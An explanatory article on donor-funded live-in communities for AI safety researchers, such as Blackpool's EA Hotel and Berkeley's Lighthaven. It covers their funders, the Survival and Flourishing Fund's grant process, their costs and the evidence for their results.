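# Privately funded live-in research communities for AI safety

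## What live-in AI safety communities are and who pays for them

In a live-in research community, people working on the same problem live and work together for anything from a few days to many months, in housing provided by the host. Since about 2009, donors have funded several of these communities for people in AI safety, which is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. The sites include a cheap hotel in an English seaside town, a small campus in Berkeley, California, a manor house near Oxford and a house in rural Vermont. Some of the donors are billionaires, while others are much less wealthy. One of the sites covers most of its costs with income from paying customers.

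Two networks, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community, supply many of the residents and much of the money. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members came to think that risks from AI were among the most important things to work on. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website about clear thinking. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was writing about the dangers of AI long before most of the industry took them seriously. The two networks share many members, though many AI safety researchers belong to neither.

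### Four forms

The places differ mostly in what a donor's money buys. The EA Hotel in Blackpool is a permanent low-cost house where residents work on their own projects, follow no curriculum, and pay little or nothing to live. Lighthaven, in Berkeley, is a campus that its owner hires out to programmes. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both Lighthaven and LessWrong, wrote in its fundraising appeal for 2026 that the site covers about 30,000 square feet and roughly breaks even on what clients pay. Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, was a country-house venue where invited groups stayed for workshops of a few days. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) admits people in cohorts for a fixed term, gives them mentors and a stipend, and arranges their housing.

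Who picks the residents depends on the type of community. The people who run a low-cost house choose residents one at a time. Those who run a campus for hire choose clients, who then choose the residents, so a donor to the campus has only an indirect say in who lives there. A cohort programme depends little on its building and could run in another city next year. These types overlap somewhat in practice. For example, Lightcone also runs its own residencies at Lighthaven.

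Organisers give many of the same reasons for housing people. Free or cheap lodging gives residents time they would otherwise spend earning rent, or doing the teaching that pays for much academic research. Eating together leads to unplanned conversations. People without a degree or a publication record can contribute, which is hard at a university. The communities also let donors meet researchers they might fund, though organisers mention this less often in recruitment notices than the other reasons.

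### The house in Santa Clara

Most of those reasons already appear in the recruiting notices of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the small non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI ran a summer internship in 2008. Its plans were still loose in early 2009, when *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* said that the institute was finding out who was available and that a summer project now looked likely.

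Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, described 15 LessWrong readers gathering that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a list of projects on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). Anna Salamon now wanted more people, on a rolling basis. The institute would pay for room and board, and for flights if needed, but offered no stipend. Applicants had to be capable, seriously aspire to rationality and care about reducing existential risk. Optional extras included brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, web design skills, management experience and a legal background. People applied by email, and Salamon urged those who doubted they were good enough to apply anyway and let the institute decide.

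By May 2010, fellows were staying for between a week and three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*. A comment on that notice quotes the diary of one fellow, Kaj Sotala, which describes how Yudkowsky had stalled on a book and came to the house to see whether writing in company would help. With Sotala sitting nearby, Yudkowsky beat his previous record for words written in a day, and he asked Sotala to come back.

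Former participants were enthusiastic too. In the LessWrong comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, a Swedish software developer recalled spending five weeks working on a forecasting website, papers and the institute's annual conference, among the most dedicated people the developer had ever met. Another said that talking with people immersed in the ideas was far more motivating than following them online. Both liked the place enough to answer a recruiting post, so their comments offer little evidence about the typical stay and none about the quality of the research.

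The same thread contains two objections that people have raised about live-in communities ever since. One reader asked why an institute with such an ambitious goal would recruit from an amateur pool like LessWrong instead of from Google, Intel or IBM. Another pointed out that a month without salary would be hard to manage. I think the second objection is more awkward for the organisers, because an unpaid residency replaces the need for credentials with a need for savings.

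Donors to the institute paid for all this, and the investor Peter Thiel was among the largest, so "billionaire-funded" is only partly accurate for the Santa Clara house. The next lasting experiment began in 2018, when Greg Colbourn, who had made money in cryptocurrency, bought the Blackpool hotel. Between late 2021 and the end of 2022, MATS took its first scholars, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX flew fellows to the Bahamas, a charity bought Wytham Abbey, Lightcone bought the Lighthaven site, and a group of young researchers set up Cavendish Labs in Vermont. FTX collapsed in November 2022. The abbey later went up for sale, while Lighthaven and MATS carried on.

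### The donors

The largest fortune behind AI safety belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist who leads the couple's giving. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion more. The foundation has no large grantmaking staff. The Observer, a New York news site, reported in July 2026 that Good Ventures holds and distributes the money, while a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, researches and recommends the grants.

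Coefficient Giving began in 2011 as a project with the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. It adopted its present name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In the accompanying press release, it attributed the change to its move from working mainly with one donor to advising several (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the money it directed in 2025 still came from one donor, Good Ventures. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion that year, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

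Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization expected to give about $2 billion across all causes in 2026 and had given $7 billion since it started, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna.

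Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype, gives on a smaller scale but has a longer history with the live-in communities. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, which exceeded his commitment of $42 million. He had set that commitment at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show its rounds growing from $2 million at the end of 2019 to about $42 million in 2023, then falling to about $24 million in 2024. The 2025 round came to roughly $35 million, and SFF planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

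Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly the third big donor. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from him and a few colleagues, committed more than $100 million in the first half of 2022 and stopped when FTX failed that November. Other cryptocurrency donors have given less, but more steadily. Colbourn paid for the Blackpool hotel with cryptocurrency money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the payment networks Ripple and Stellar, as a funder alongside Tallinn.

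The next wave of donors will probably come from AI companies. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at its stock market debut price. Many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Existing donors also have a stake in the industry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 the couple moved that holding, worth perhaps $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn remain heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would shrink several supposedly separate sources of money at once.

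A live-in community still can't count on a share of this money. Lightcone needed about $2 million to get through 2026, a very small amount compared with Coefficient Giving's August total, and had to appeal to the public for it. Lightcone says several institutions that used to fund it still consider its work cost-effective but have stopped or cut back because of political or institutional constraints. Lightcone has an interest in that explanation, but the gap between the two figures suggests that willing donors are scarcer than money.

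### How the money travels

The simplest route is a direct grant, in which a foundation pays an organisation to rent rooms, hire staff or buy a building. With a grant through an intermediary, the donor lets someone else make some of the funding decisions. Tallinn's money sometimes passes through two intermediaries. SFF's total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants, a programme run by Lightcone, had organised. Lightcone, which owns a campus funded partly by donations, was therefore also helping to decide where a donor's money went.

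An organization that takes out a loan secured on its building owns the property but owes interest whether or not the rooms are full. If payments stop, the lender can claim the building and sell it, whereas a funder can't recover a grant already spent on a disappointing project. Lightcone bought Lighthaven with a loan from Tallinn and owes about $1 million a year in interest.

In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives a grant on behalf of a project that is not a charity, takes legal responsibility for how the project spends it, and often keeps a small percentage as a fee. This lets a few researchers in a shared house take foundation money without first setting up a charity. SFF will not recommend grants to individuals, including independent researchers, who have no sponsor.

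Under this arrangement, some hosts also receive grants on behalf of other projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Lightcone as the recipient of $1.31 million for its own work and as the receiving charity for four other projects. These include the research of John Wentworth and of David Lorell, whose recommended grants total about $1.2 million.

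### The S-process

SFF decides who gets what by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". It combines the judgements of several independent evaluators without asking them to agree. The details change from round to round, but it goes roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies. A "speculator", someone whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, may approve an early payment, and that approval guarantees the application a place in the round.
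2. SFF and the funder invite the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. There were twelve in 2025, three of them anonymous.
3. The recommenders declare their personal and financial ties to applicants, and the group votes on which ties amount to conflicts. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but stays out of the discussion and cannot allocate money to it. This is recusal.
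4. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve: how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars would be useful at all, and how quickly the value falls in between.
5. The recommenders meet, argue and redraw their curves until the last meeting ends, when the software locks them.
6. The funder draws curves as well, but over the recommenders, to settle how much money each one's judgement should steer.
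7. The software then lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, one of them places a small slice of money ($1,000 in the 2021 rounds) wherever that person's curve is highest, given what each applicant has already received.
8. The funder makes any final adjustments and pays. A round takes six to eight months.

In a hypothetical example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, take turns allocating $100,000 each. Ana values the first dollar to a shared house at 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling linearly to zero at $200,000. Ana values the first dollar to a summer school at 6 points, falling linearly to zero at $300,000. Ben thinks the house is worthless and gives everything to the school, which lowers the value Ana places on the next dollar there. Even after both have allocated all their money, Ana values the next dollar at 5 points for the house and 4 for the school, so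 all of Ana's money goes to the house. The house receives half the total, even though Ben would have given it nothing.

SFF says it designed the system to generally favour projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than require that a project excite all of them. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the decision. A simulated extra recommender that averages everyone's curves partly offsets the influence of any one person, but it accounted for only about a tenth of that year's money. The system helps unusual households with few publications, since one convinced evaluator can be enough to get them funded. It could also fund a project that most of the panel thinks harmful, because recommenders have no veto.

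Recusal has a similar limit, because it stops evaluators from recommending money for their own employer but doesn't stop their fellow evaluators from recommending it. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, both served on the main panel in 2025, and MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of it came from the main panel. The remaining $1.56 million came from a three-person panel concerned with AI and freedom, which is roughly the pattern recusal would produce.

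### The cases

The table lists the main cases, with a dash where a building's ownership is unclear. Effective Ventures, which appears in the table, was the charity that housed several of the best-known EA organisations.

| Place | Years | Main funder | Owner of the building | Number housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute visiting fellows, Santa Clara | From 2009 | Donors to the institute | — | 15 in summer 2009 |
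| EA Hotel, Blackpool | From 2018 | Greg Colbourn at first, then grants and donations | Colbourn, at the time of purchase | 17 bedrooms |
| MATS, mainly Berkeley | From 2021 | Coefficient Giving, with smaller donors | Outside landlords | About 100 per intake by 2025 |
| FTX fellowship, Bahamas | 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX | — | Changing groups of fellows |
| Wytham Abbey, near Oxford | Bought 2022, for sale 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Effective Ventures | Workshop groups, for days at a time |
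| Lighthaven, Berkeley | Bought 2022 | Jaan Tallinn (loan), clients' fees, donations | Lightcone | Varies with the programme |
| Cavendish Labs, Vermont | From 2022 | Grants and donations | — | A small household |

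## The EA Hotel in Blackpool

Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England, has many old hotels and fewer holidaymakers than it once had. In 2018 Greg Colbourn bought a 17-bedroom hotel there for £130,000, using profits from cryptocurrency. Colbourn, who had run a 3D-printing business, could afford only the building and a year of running costs, and he hoped other donors would fund it after that.

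In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, Colbourn (2018) invited people to live in the hotel for free while they studied, did research or started a project. He calculated that a rent of about £45 per person per month would give a 7% annual return on the purchase price. With food, bills and a small allowance, he thought a resident might cost as little as £5,700 a year. Residents would pledge to do the most good they could during their stay, but wouldn't have to write a detailed grant application. Colbourn thought he could be this lenient because he didn't expect many people to want to live in Blackpool.

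He had mixed feelings about slackers. He had procrastinated through most of his own PhD, and during that time he discovered LessWrong and the 3D printing that later became his business. He proposed light checks: a one-page progress report every three months, perhaps a probation period, and a two-year limit on free stays.

His money for the first year didn't last long. The EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page lists nine fundraising posts between December 2018 and November 2020. The fifth, from October 2019, was titled "Out of runway!", runway being how many months an organisation can operate on the money it has. In January 2020 the hotel became the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, or CEEALAR, and the Charity Commission's *Governance* page dates its registration as a charity to that June. The number of residents fell to four during the pandemic and didn't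 return to 15 until the end of 2021.

Colbourn had meanwhile bought the derelict building next door. He renovated it at his own expense and had given it to the charity by August 2024, which raised the total from 17 bedrooms to 29.

### Money from larger donors

The hotel gained large donors gradually. By June 2022 it had received a little over $80,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The FTX Future Fund added $125,000 in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) then listed $224,000 from Tallinn.

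Tallinn's grant of $224,000 is about £184,000 at the exchange rate in the charity's accounts. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) records donations of £184,507 for the year to October 2023. Tallinn can't have supplied all of that, since CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* credits guests and alumni with about 7.4% of the year's funding. But if his grant arrived in full that year, he paid for most of what the hotel did. So "billionaire-funded" is wrong for the EA Hotel's founding and only partly right for its later years, when it came to depend on a few very rich people's funds.

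The hotel's dependence on donations nearly closed it. In November 2023 CEEALAR announced that SFF, its largest single donor, had turned it down for funding and that it had less than four months' money left. Alumni and supporters gave enough to keep it open a little longer, and guests took over daily chores so that staff could look for funders. According to CEEALAR (2024), it had just over a month's money left when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave it an emergency grant. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had rejected the hotel before, then paid for another full year.

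Someone on the board may also have lent the charity money. The balance sheet for October 2023 shows £89,649 owed on a directors' loan account, which normally records money lent by directors. The charity had only £77,235 in cash and cryptocurrency at the time. The trustees' statement, which Colbourn signed ten months later, says the charity has no debts, so the charity may have repaid the loan in between, or the lender may have written it off.

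### Getting a room

Applying takes between 30 minutes and an hour. CEEALAR asks for a project, a timeline and a reason why the hotel would make a difference, but not for credentials. It usually decides within 7 to 14 days, though staff may wait until eight weeks before the arrival date if they want to put together a group that will work well together.

A first stay lasts up to six weeks. Residents can then apply for extensions of up to three months at a time, to a maximum total stay of twelve months. Staff consider the resident's progress, contribution to the community and fit with the hotel's aims. These terms are much stricter than Colbourn's original offer of two years.

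Between 15 and 20 people live there at a time, each in a private room or sharing with one other person. They pay between £0 and £900 a month for the room and vegan food, depending on their means. Some also get a stipend, though the charity spent only £2,994 on stipends in 2022/23. Residents take turns cooking dinner, which Colbourn originally planned to leave to staff.

The hotel also takes "patrons", guests who share its aims and can afford to pay for their own stay, at £30 a night or more. CEEALAR says their money subsidises the other residents, but whether it does depends on how full the hotel is. Thirty pounds a night is about £900 a month, less than the average cost of housing someone on the 2026 budget. A patron in an otherwise empty room still brings in more than the extra food and heating cost, but one who takes the last free room from a researcher may not help much.

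### The argument from missed talent

*CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025), written after Attila Ujvari became director that July, makes the case for the hotel. Grantmakers have to judge strangers, so they sensibly look for credentials and past work. This filters out some people who could do a lot of good, such as founders whose projects are too young for a cautious funder, people changing career, and researchers whose ideas don't fit an existing category. Many of them probably never apply because they expect to be rejected.

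CEEALAR thinks it can take chances on these people because its staff live and work beside them. Over six weeks the staff see how a resident thinks, works with others and copes when something goes wrong, which is hard to learn from a grant form. If the stay goes badly, they can refuse to extend it. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, made a similar point in the comments on Colbourn's copy of *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Cooper argued that a funder who hands over a lump sum has little influence afterwards, while the hotel can help residents during their stay and so can accept a wider range of people.

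At £1,125 a month, a year's stay costs £13,500, which would also pay for eight or nine first stays of six weeks. If one person in nine is exceptional, a short trial is a cheap way to find out which one, provided that staff can recognise exceptional people.

That proviso seems to be the weakest part of the argument. People who share a house with a researcher can learn a lot about their work habits and temperament, but much less about whether their research is correct. Judging that takes someone who knows the field, and the hotel's permanent managers look after operations and community life. CEEALAR's plan to bring in mentors from partner organisations would help. Staff may also favour residents who are good company, especially since contribution to the community counts towards an extension. One supporter praised the hotel as a place to work "without constantly performing for funders", but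 residents who want to stay longer still have to impress people they live with.

No one knows how much talent grantmakers miss, partly because people who never apply are hard to count. Researchers could track rejected applicants to see how many did good work anyway, but CEEALAR's evidence consists mostly of stories about people who came to Blackpool and did well.

### What a month costs

In a funding appeal, CEEALAR put its full 2026 budget at £270,000 for about 20 residents at a time, or £1,125 per resident per month. But the same appeal gives a funding gap of £330,000 and describes it as about 90% of the projected budget, which implies a budget near £367,000, or about £1,530 per resident per month. The £270,000 and £330,000 figures must cover different things, because a funding gap can't be bigger than the whole budget. Roof repairs of £30,000 would explain only half of the £60,000 difference.

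The filed accounts suggest that costs were lower in the past. In the year to October 2023 the charity spent £196,162, or about £16,300 a month, including £83,469 on wages, £22,056 on repairs, and £21,828 on heat, light and power. Yet in late 2023 CEEALAR told potential donors that hosting an average of 20 people cost £12,500 a month, or £625 each. Some of the repairs may have been one-off, but even without any repairs the charity would have spent about £14,500 a month, so £625 looks too low.

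The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page lists spending of about £165,600 for the following year. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) puts average occupancy at 56%, partly because the charity was short of money for some of the year. If that means 56% of 29 bedrooms, with one person in each, the hotel housed about 16 people and spent roughly £860 per person per month. The monthly figure is uncertain because CEEALAR said it usually had 12 to 20 grantees that year, which would give a range of £690 to £1,150.

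| Basis | Cost per year | Residents | Cost per resident-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbourn's 2018 plan | £5,700 per person | — | £475 |
| CEEALAR's figure for donors, late 2023 | £150,000 | 20 | £625 |
| Accounts, 2022/23 | £196,162 | 20 (CEEALAR's average) | £817 |
| Accounts, 2023/24 | £165,577 | About 16 | About £860 |
| 2026 budget as stated | £270,000 | 20 | £1,125 |
| 2026 budget implied by the gap | About £367,000 | 20 | About £1,530 |

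The charity owns its buildings, so the figures from its accounts don't include rent, and a similar hotel in rented premises would cost more. The stated 2026 budget is 63% higher than what the charity spent in 2023/24. Some of that budget would go on new programmes and building work, so it is a poor guide to the cost of giving someone a room and three meals a day.

An independent examiner found no material concerns in either year's accounts. The trustees acknowledge one weakness in their controls. Their bank lets them require two people to approve a large payment, but one person could split the payment into smaller amounts and approve each alone.

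### Results, and what guests can know about them

CEEALAR had hosted 66 grantees in 2025 by November, 36% more than the year before, which implies about 49 in 2024. It had hosted 60 in 2023, so most of the growth made up for the drop in 2024.

CEEALAR also claims a 106% increase in productivity "vs. the counterfactual", meaning that residents get slightly more than twice as much done as they would have if they hadn't come. It gave no method or sample size with the figure, which probably comes from the survey that every guest has to complete before leaving.

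Guests can report fairly well what they did in Blackpool, but they can only estimate how much they would have done otherwise. Somebody who has cleared six weeks for a project might have worked unusually hard anywhere. Guests may also overstate the difference, because they have just had cheap or free lodging from people they may have come to like, and they may know that the hotel needs good numbers to survive. Making the survey compulsory is sensible, since unhappy guests can't ignore it, but it doesn't make each guest's estimate more accurate. The same doubts apply to the finding that 89% said CEEALAR was more impactful than EA Global, a conference that lasts a few days.

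The alumni figures also depend on who replies. When CEEALAR contacted former guests in 2023, 80% of those who responded were working in EA, most of them on AI safety. The same year, its operations manager gave a more cautious estimate on Manifund: at least half of the roughly 200 past guests the hotel knew something about still worked in EA cause areas. He thought at least a third of that half, or about 33 people, had had no other way to start or continue such work, and about 10 held high-impact roles, such as an engineering job at the AI company DeepMind. He apologised for the lack of firm data. The two shares cover different groups and aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap of that size if successful alumni are more willing to reply.

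Individual cases are more informative because a reader can follow what happened. The best one is probably ML4Good, which runs intensive AI safety courses. Two people who had worked in banking and technology, and whose only experience in EA was volunteering, met at the hotel and won funding in October 2023 to start its British branch. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as a separate organisation, with an 18-month grant for 18 courses. The EA Hotel had tried to document such cases as early as 2019, including that of Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher who had lost motivation working alone in Sweden after an internship at MIRI. In Blackpool she rediscovered that she liked organising things, and she began to run AI safety events. The hotel also helped to inspire Cavendish Labs.

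The hotel plausibly made the difference for these people, but several of them might have found another route. CEEALAR could test this better by drawing lots, when rooms are scarce, among the applicants staff find hardest to decide on, and comparing those admitted with those turned away a year or two later. Controlled studies of people working side by side have been done in other workplaces, but CEEALAR's figures don't come from one. It plans to follow up with alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months, which would produce a much better record of what residents go on to do, but without a comparison group.

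### Burnout, the roof and a fellowship

When a prospective donor asked in 2023 about harm from so many people living and working together, the operations manager said that most of the hotel's serious failures had affected staff rather than guests, and that burnout had been a recurring problem. The charity had little money in reserve, so it was slow to hire, and a few people did too much work. Some of them also lived at the hotel. In 2022 it raised managers' salaries to about the British median of £31,286, plus food and a room.

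Colbourn ran CEEALAR until July 2025, then stepped down to spend more time on efforts to slow or stop the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He remains one of three trustees. In August the trustees reported having enough money to last until the middle of 2026. By late November Ujvari and colleagues had only enough for about four more months, and the original roof of the 19th-century building was at risk of collapse.

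The hotel's appeal asked for £30,000 for the roof as a bare minimum. It also proposed two one- or two-week hackathons and a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people with technical, policy, legal or operations backgrounds. The hotel had been moving towards AI safety for years. In 2023, between a third and a half of its guests worked on the subject at any one time, and from September to December 2024 the hotel focused its recruitment and events on it.

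Several people who like the hotel disliked giving structured programmes priority. One argued that there are already plenty of AI safety fellowships, but few places where people can work on something that may take months to show results. Cooper thought that completely replacing open-ended stays would lose much of the hotel's value and rely too heavily on AI catastrophe happening within the next few years, though he accepted that the hotel might have to offer what funders would pay for. CEEALAR replied that it wanted both kinds of stay. It acknowledged that "We subsidize housing for self-directed people" is hard for a funder to evaluate, while a fixed programme with tracked outcomes makes it clear what the funder is paying for.

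The critics' concern about space is also reasonable, because a fellowship of 10 to 15 people would fill most of a house that usually holds 15 to 20, unless CEEALAR uses more of its 29 bedrooms. But some residents lose direction without structure, and beginners may benefit most from being in a group. MATS has a high bar for entry, and someone from the programme offered resources and accreditation for a version in Blackpool.

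The hotel's financial prospects improved sharply in 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $646,000 from Tallinn and another $239,000 in matching money. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, such pledges commit the funder to matching outside donations up to a set amount. At the exchange rate in the 2025 appeal, the $646,000 alone would cover about 22 months of the stated budget, or 16 months of the larger one. Dustin Moskovitz also funded many organisations in that round, but CEEALAR's recommendation is from Tallinn alone.

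CEEALAR had hoped to rely less on institutions by getting 30% of its budget from other sources, up from 16%. If Tallinn pays the full recommendation, CEEALAR will have a long runway but will depend more than ever on him, and his fund turned it down in 2023. There seems to be no public account yet of whether the roof has been repaired or the fellowship has begun.

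## Lighthaven in Berkeley

Jaan Tallinn also funded Lighthaven, but mostly through a loan. In November 2022 Lightcone Infrastructure borrowed from him to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, and turned it into a campus for hire. "Billionaire-funded" describes the purchase better than the running costs, most of which clients pay. Lightcone covers the rest largely with gifts from individuals.

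### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Before it owned a hotel, Lightcone rented offices in a Berkeley WeWork for people working on AI safety or on other threats to human survival. The offices opened in August 2021 and cost about $110,000 a month, including $35,000 for food and drink. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used them.

Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the hotel, but in January 2023 it told members that it would close them in March instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that the offices made sense only if EA, the rationalist community and AI safety research were roughly on track to solve the problems they had taken on. He had doubted this for a while, and the collapse of FTX made him doubt it more. In October 2022, before the collapse, he had already listed his worries that people concerned about AI had caused a good deal of the progress towards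 more powerful AI, and that the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy. He admitted that he had given in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people.

His colleague Ben Pace had more practical reasons. Running two sites took too much staff time. An office also leaves its hosts little room to experiment, because they have promised people desks and then have to let them work undisturbed. Pace would have preferred something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent researchers.

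That is fairly close to what Lighthaven became, but given Habryka's doubts, it is odd that Lightcone kept a property that cost far more than the offices. Timing explains part of this, since Lightcone completed the purchase a week before FTX went bankrupt. Habryka also hoped that owning a place would help Lightcone build a more separate culture that bad actors could not exploit so easily. Hiring out the venue seems an awkward way to do that, because other organisations run nearly all the events.

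### The campus and the people who use it

The campus had seven buildings when Lightcone Infrastructure opened it for bookings, including a guesthouse a block away. The buildings contain 34 bedrooms, and four small meeting rooms can also serve as bedrooms. The commonly cited area of 30,000 square feet seems to include about 10,000 square feet outdoors.

Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, contrasts Lighthaven with ordinary conferences, where people usually talk standing in hallways and a good conversation can grow to 20 people because nothing limits its size. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and out, that hold about eight people at most, so big groups tend to split up. Habryka took many of the design ideas from the architect Christopher Alexander. Pace pointed out that owning the site also helps, because Lightcone could nail whiteboards along every wall without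 asking a landlord and turn whole buildings from housing into a conference venue within a few days.

At conferences whose organisers agreed to ask guests about the venue, Lighthaven's median rating was 10 out of 10. This is good evidence that it is a pleasant place to hold a conference, but it doesn't show that people think better there. Habryka wrote in late 2024 that it would take another two or three years to tell whether the campus had improved the ideas that people publish on LessWrong and elsewhere.

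Lighthaven hosts more than 35 programmes and large events a year, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. One is Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. MATS was the biggest tenant until it decided to move out. Lightcone ran only two of the 2025 events itself, LessOnline and Inkhaven. LessOnline, a conference for bloggers, drew over 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven was a month-long writing residency.

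Habryka also wants people to stay for longer. He describes a campus where many visitors pass through for a weekend or a few weeks and a few settle, first as visiting fellows and eventually as permanent researchers. By late 2024 Lightcone was supporting six long-term residents, including John Wentworth and David Lorell. Habryka also hoped to house a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that had closed. A year later he was still considering the idea but had left it out of his plans, because he no longer thought "successor" was the right word for what he wanted.

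Some of the newer guests are not researchers. *Open Thread 431*, on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, announced scholarships for several dozen social media influencers to spend July 2026 at Lighthaven learning about AI and making videos. The musician Grimes was among the mentors. The campus also holds events that anyone can attend, such as Astral Codex Ten's *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* in June 2026, which was free and required no prior knowledge of the blog.

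Outsiders don't always enjoy the place. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) describes an evening among soft-handed people with craft drinks who were "having a really good time in the world they have created for themselves". This is one visitor's impression, but it is probably a common reaction to a community that discusses human extinction in comfortable gardens.

Mikhail Samin, who advises donors against giving to Lightcone, objects to Lighthaven hosting an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. In a comment under Lightcone Infrastructure's opening announcement, an employee wrote that they were mostly happy to trade with anyone, and that a client's worldview mainly affected whether it got a discount. A venue that needs the income will find it hard to be much stricter. Donors who want to support only AI safety would also be supporting a business with a wide range of customers.

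### What clients pay

When Lighthaven opened, retreats and conferences cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, and parties $25 to $75. Lightcone gave large discounts to projects it thought would do good, and sometimes charged them nothing. Prices in 2026 look similar. PartySlate's *Lighthaven*, a listing for event planners, gives prices of $50 to $125 per person and recommends the campus for weddings, among other things. Tagvenue, another booking site, offers one of the larger houses from $150 per person.

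Thirty days at Lighthaven's opening price for retreats would cost between $3,000 and $7,500, at least about twice the EA Hotel's stated 2026 budget of £1,125 per resident per month. The comparison is inexact because Lighthaven's figure is a price charged to clients, while the EA Hotel's is a cost to the host.

For organisations it already knew, Lightcone set prices in 2024 by splitting the benefit:

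1. The client states the highest price it would pay before preferring its next-best venue.
2. Lightcone estimates what hosting the event would add to its own costs.
3. The client pays the amount halfway between the two.

If an event adds $20,000 to Lightcone's costs and the client would pay up to $40,000, the price is $30,000 and each side comes out $10,000 ahead. Clients on average do value an event at about twice what it cost Lightcone to host, so the value to them is about 1.33 times what they pay.

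Habryka applies that ratio to all of Lighthaven's income. In 2025 he expected events to bring in about $3.1 million, which would make them worth about $4.1 million to the clients, more than the campus cost to run. He therefore argues that anyone who thinks the client organisations are worth funding should think the same of Lighthaven.

The estimate could be too low, since clients who expect to split the difference have a reason to understate what they would pay. But the estimate also assumes that the ratio for organisations with an existing relationship holds for everyone else, and that a dollar of value to any client is worth a dollar to a donor, which is doubtful for clients such as wedding parties.

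### Inkhaven

In November 2025, 41 writers paid to live at Lighthaven for a month and publish a blog post every day. They brought in $2,000 to $4,000 each, and around half of them needed financial help. Sponsors added about $75,000. Lightcone estimates that it still lost about $50,000, mainly because it gave up the rent it could have earned from someone else.

Inkhaven is a writing residency, not an AI safety programme, but the statistics on it are unusually good for a live-in community. LessWrong readers vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

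| LessWrong posts, November 2025 | By Inkhaven writers | By everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 212 | 536 |
| Average karma | 50 | 27.8 |
| Posts in the month's top 20 | 11 | 9 |

Lightcone concluded that Inkhaven posts were about twice as likely to reach the top 20, because they made up 28% of all posts and 55% of the top 20. Compared directly with other posts, they were roughly three times as likely to reach it, at about 5.2% versus 1.7%.

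It is less clear how much of this came from living together. People who pay to spend a month writing are probably keener than the average LessWrong poster, and may be better writers. They may also have posted only their best work there. If all 41 published daily, they wrote about 1,230 posts, and only about a sixth appeared on the site. Residents and staff could also vote for one another's posts. A better test would compare the same writers' posts before, during and after the residency. Even then, karma measures what LessWrong readers like, which is not always the most accurate or useful work.

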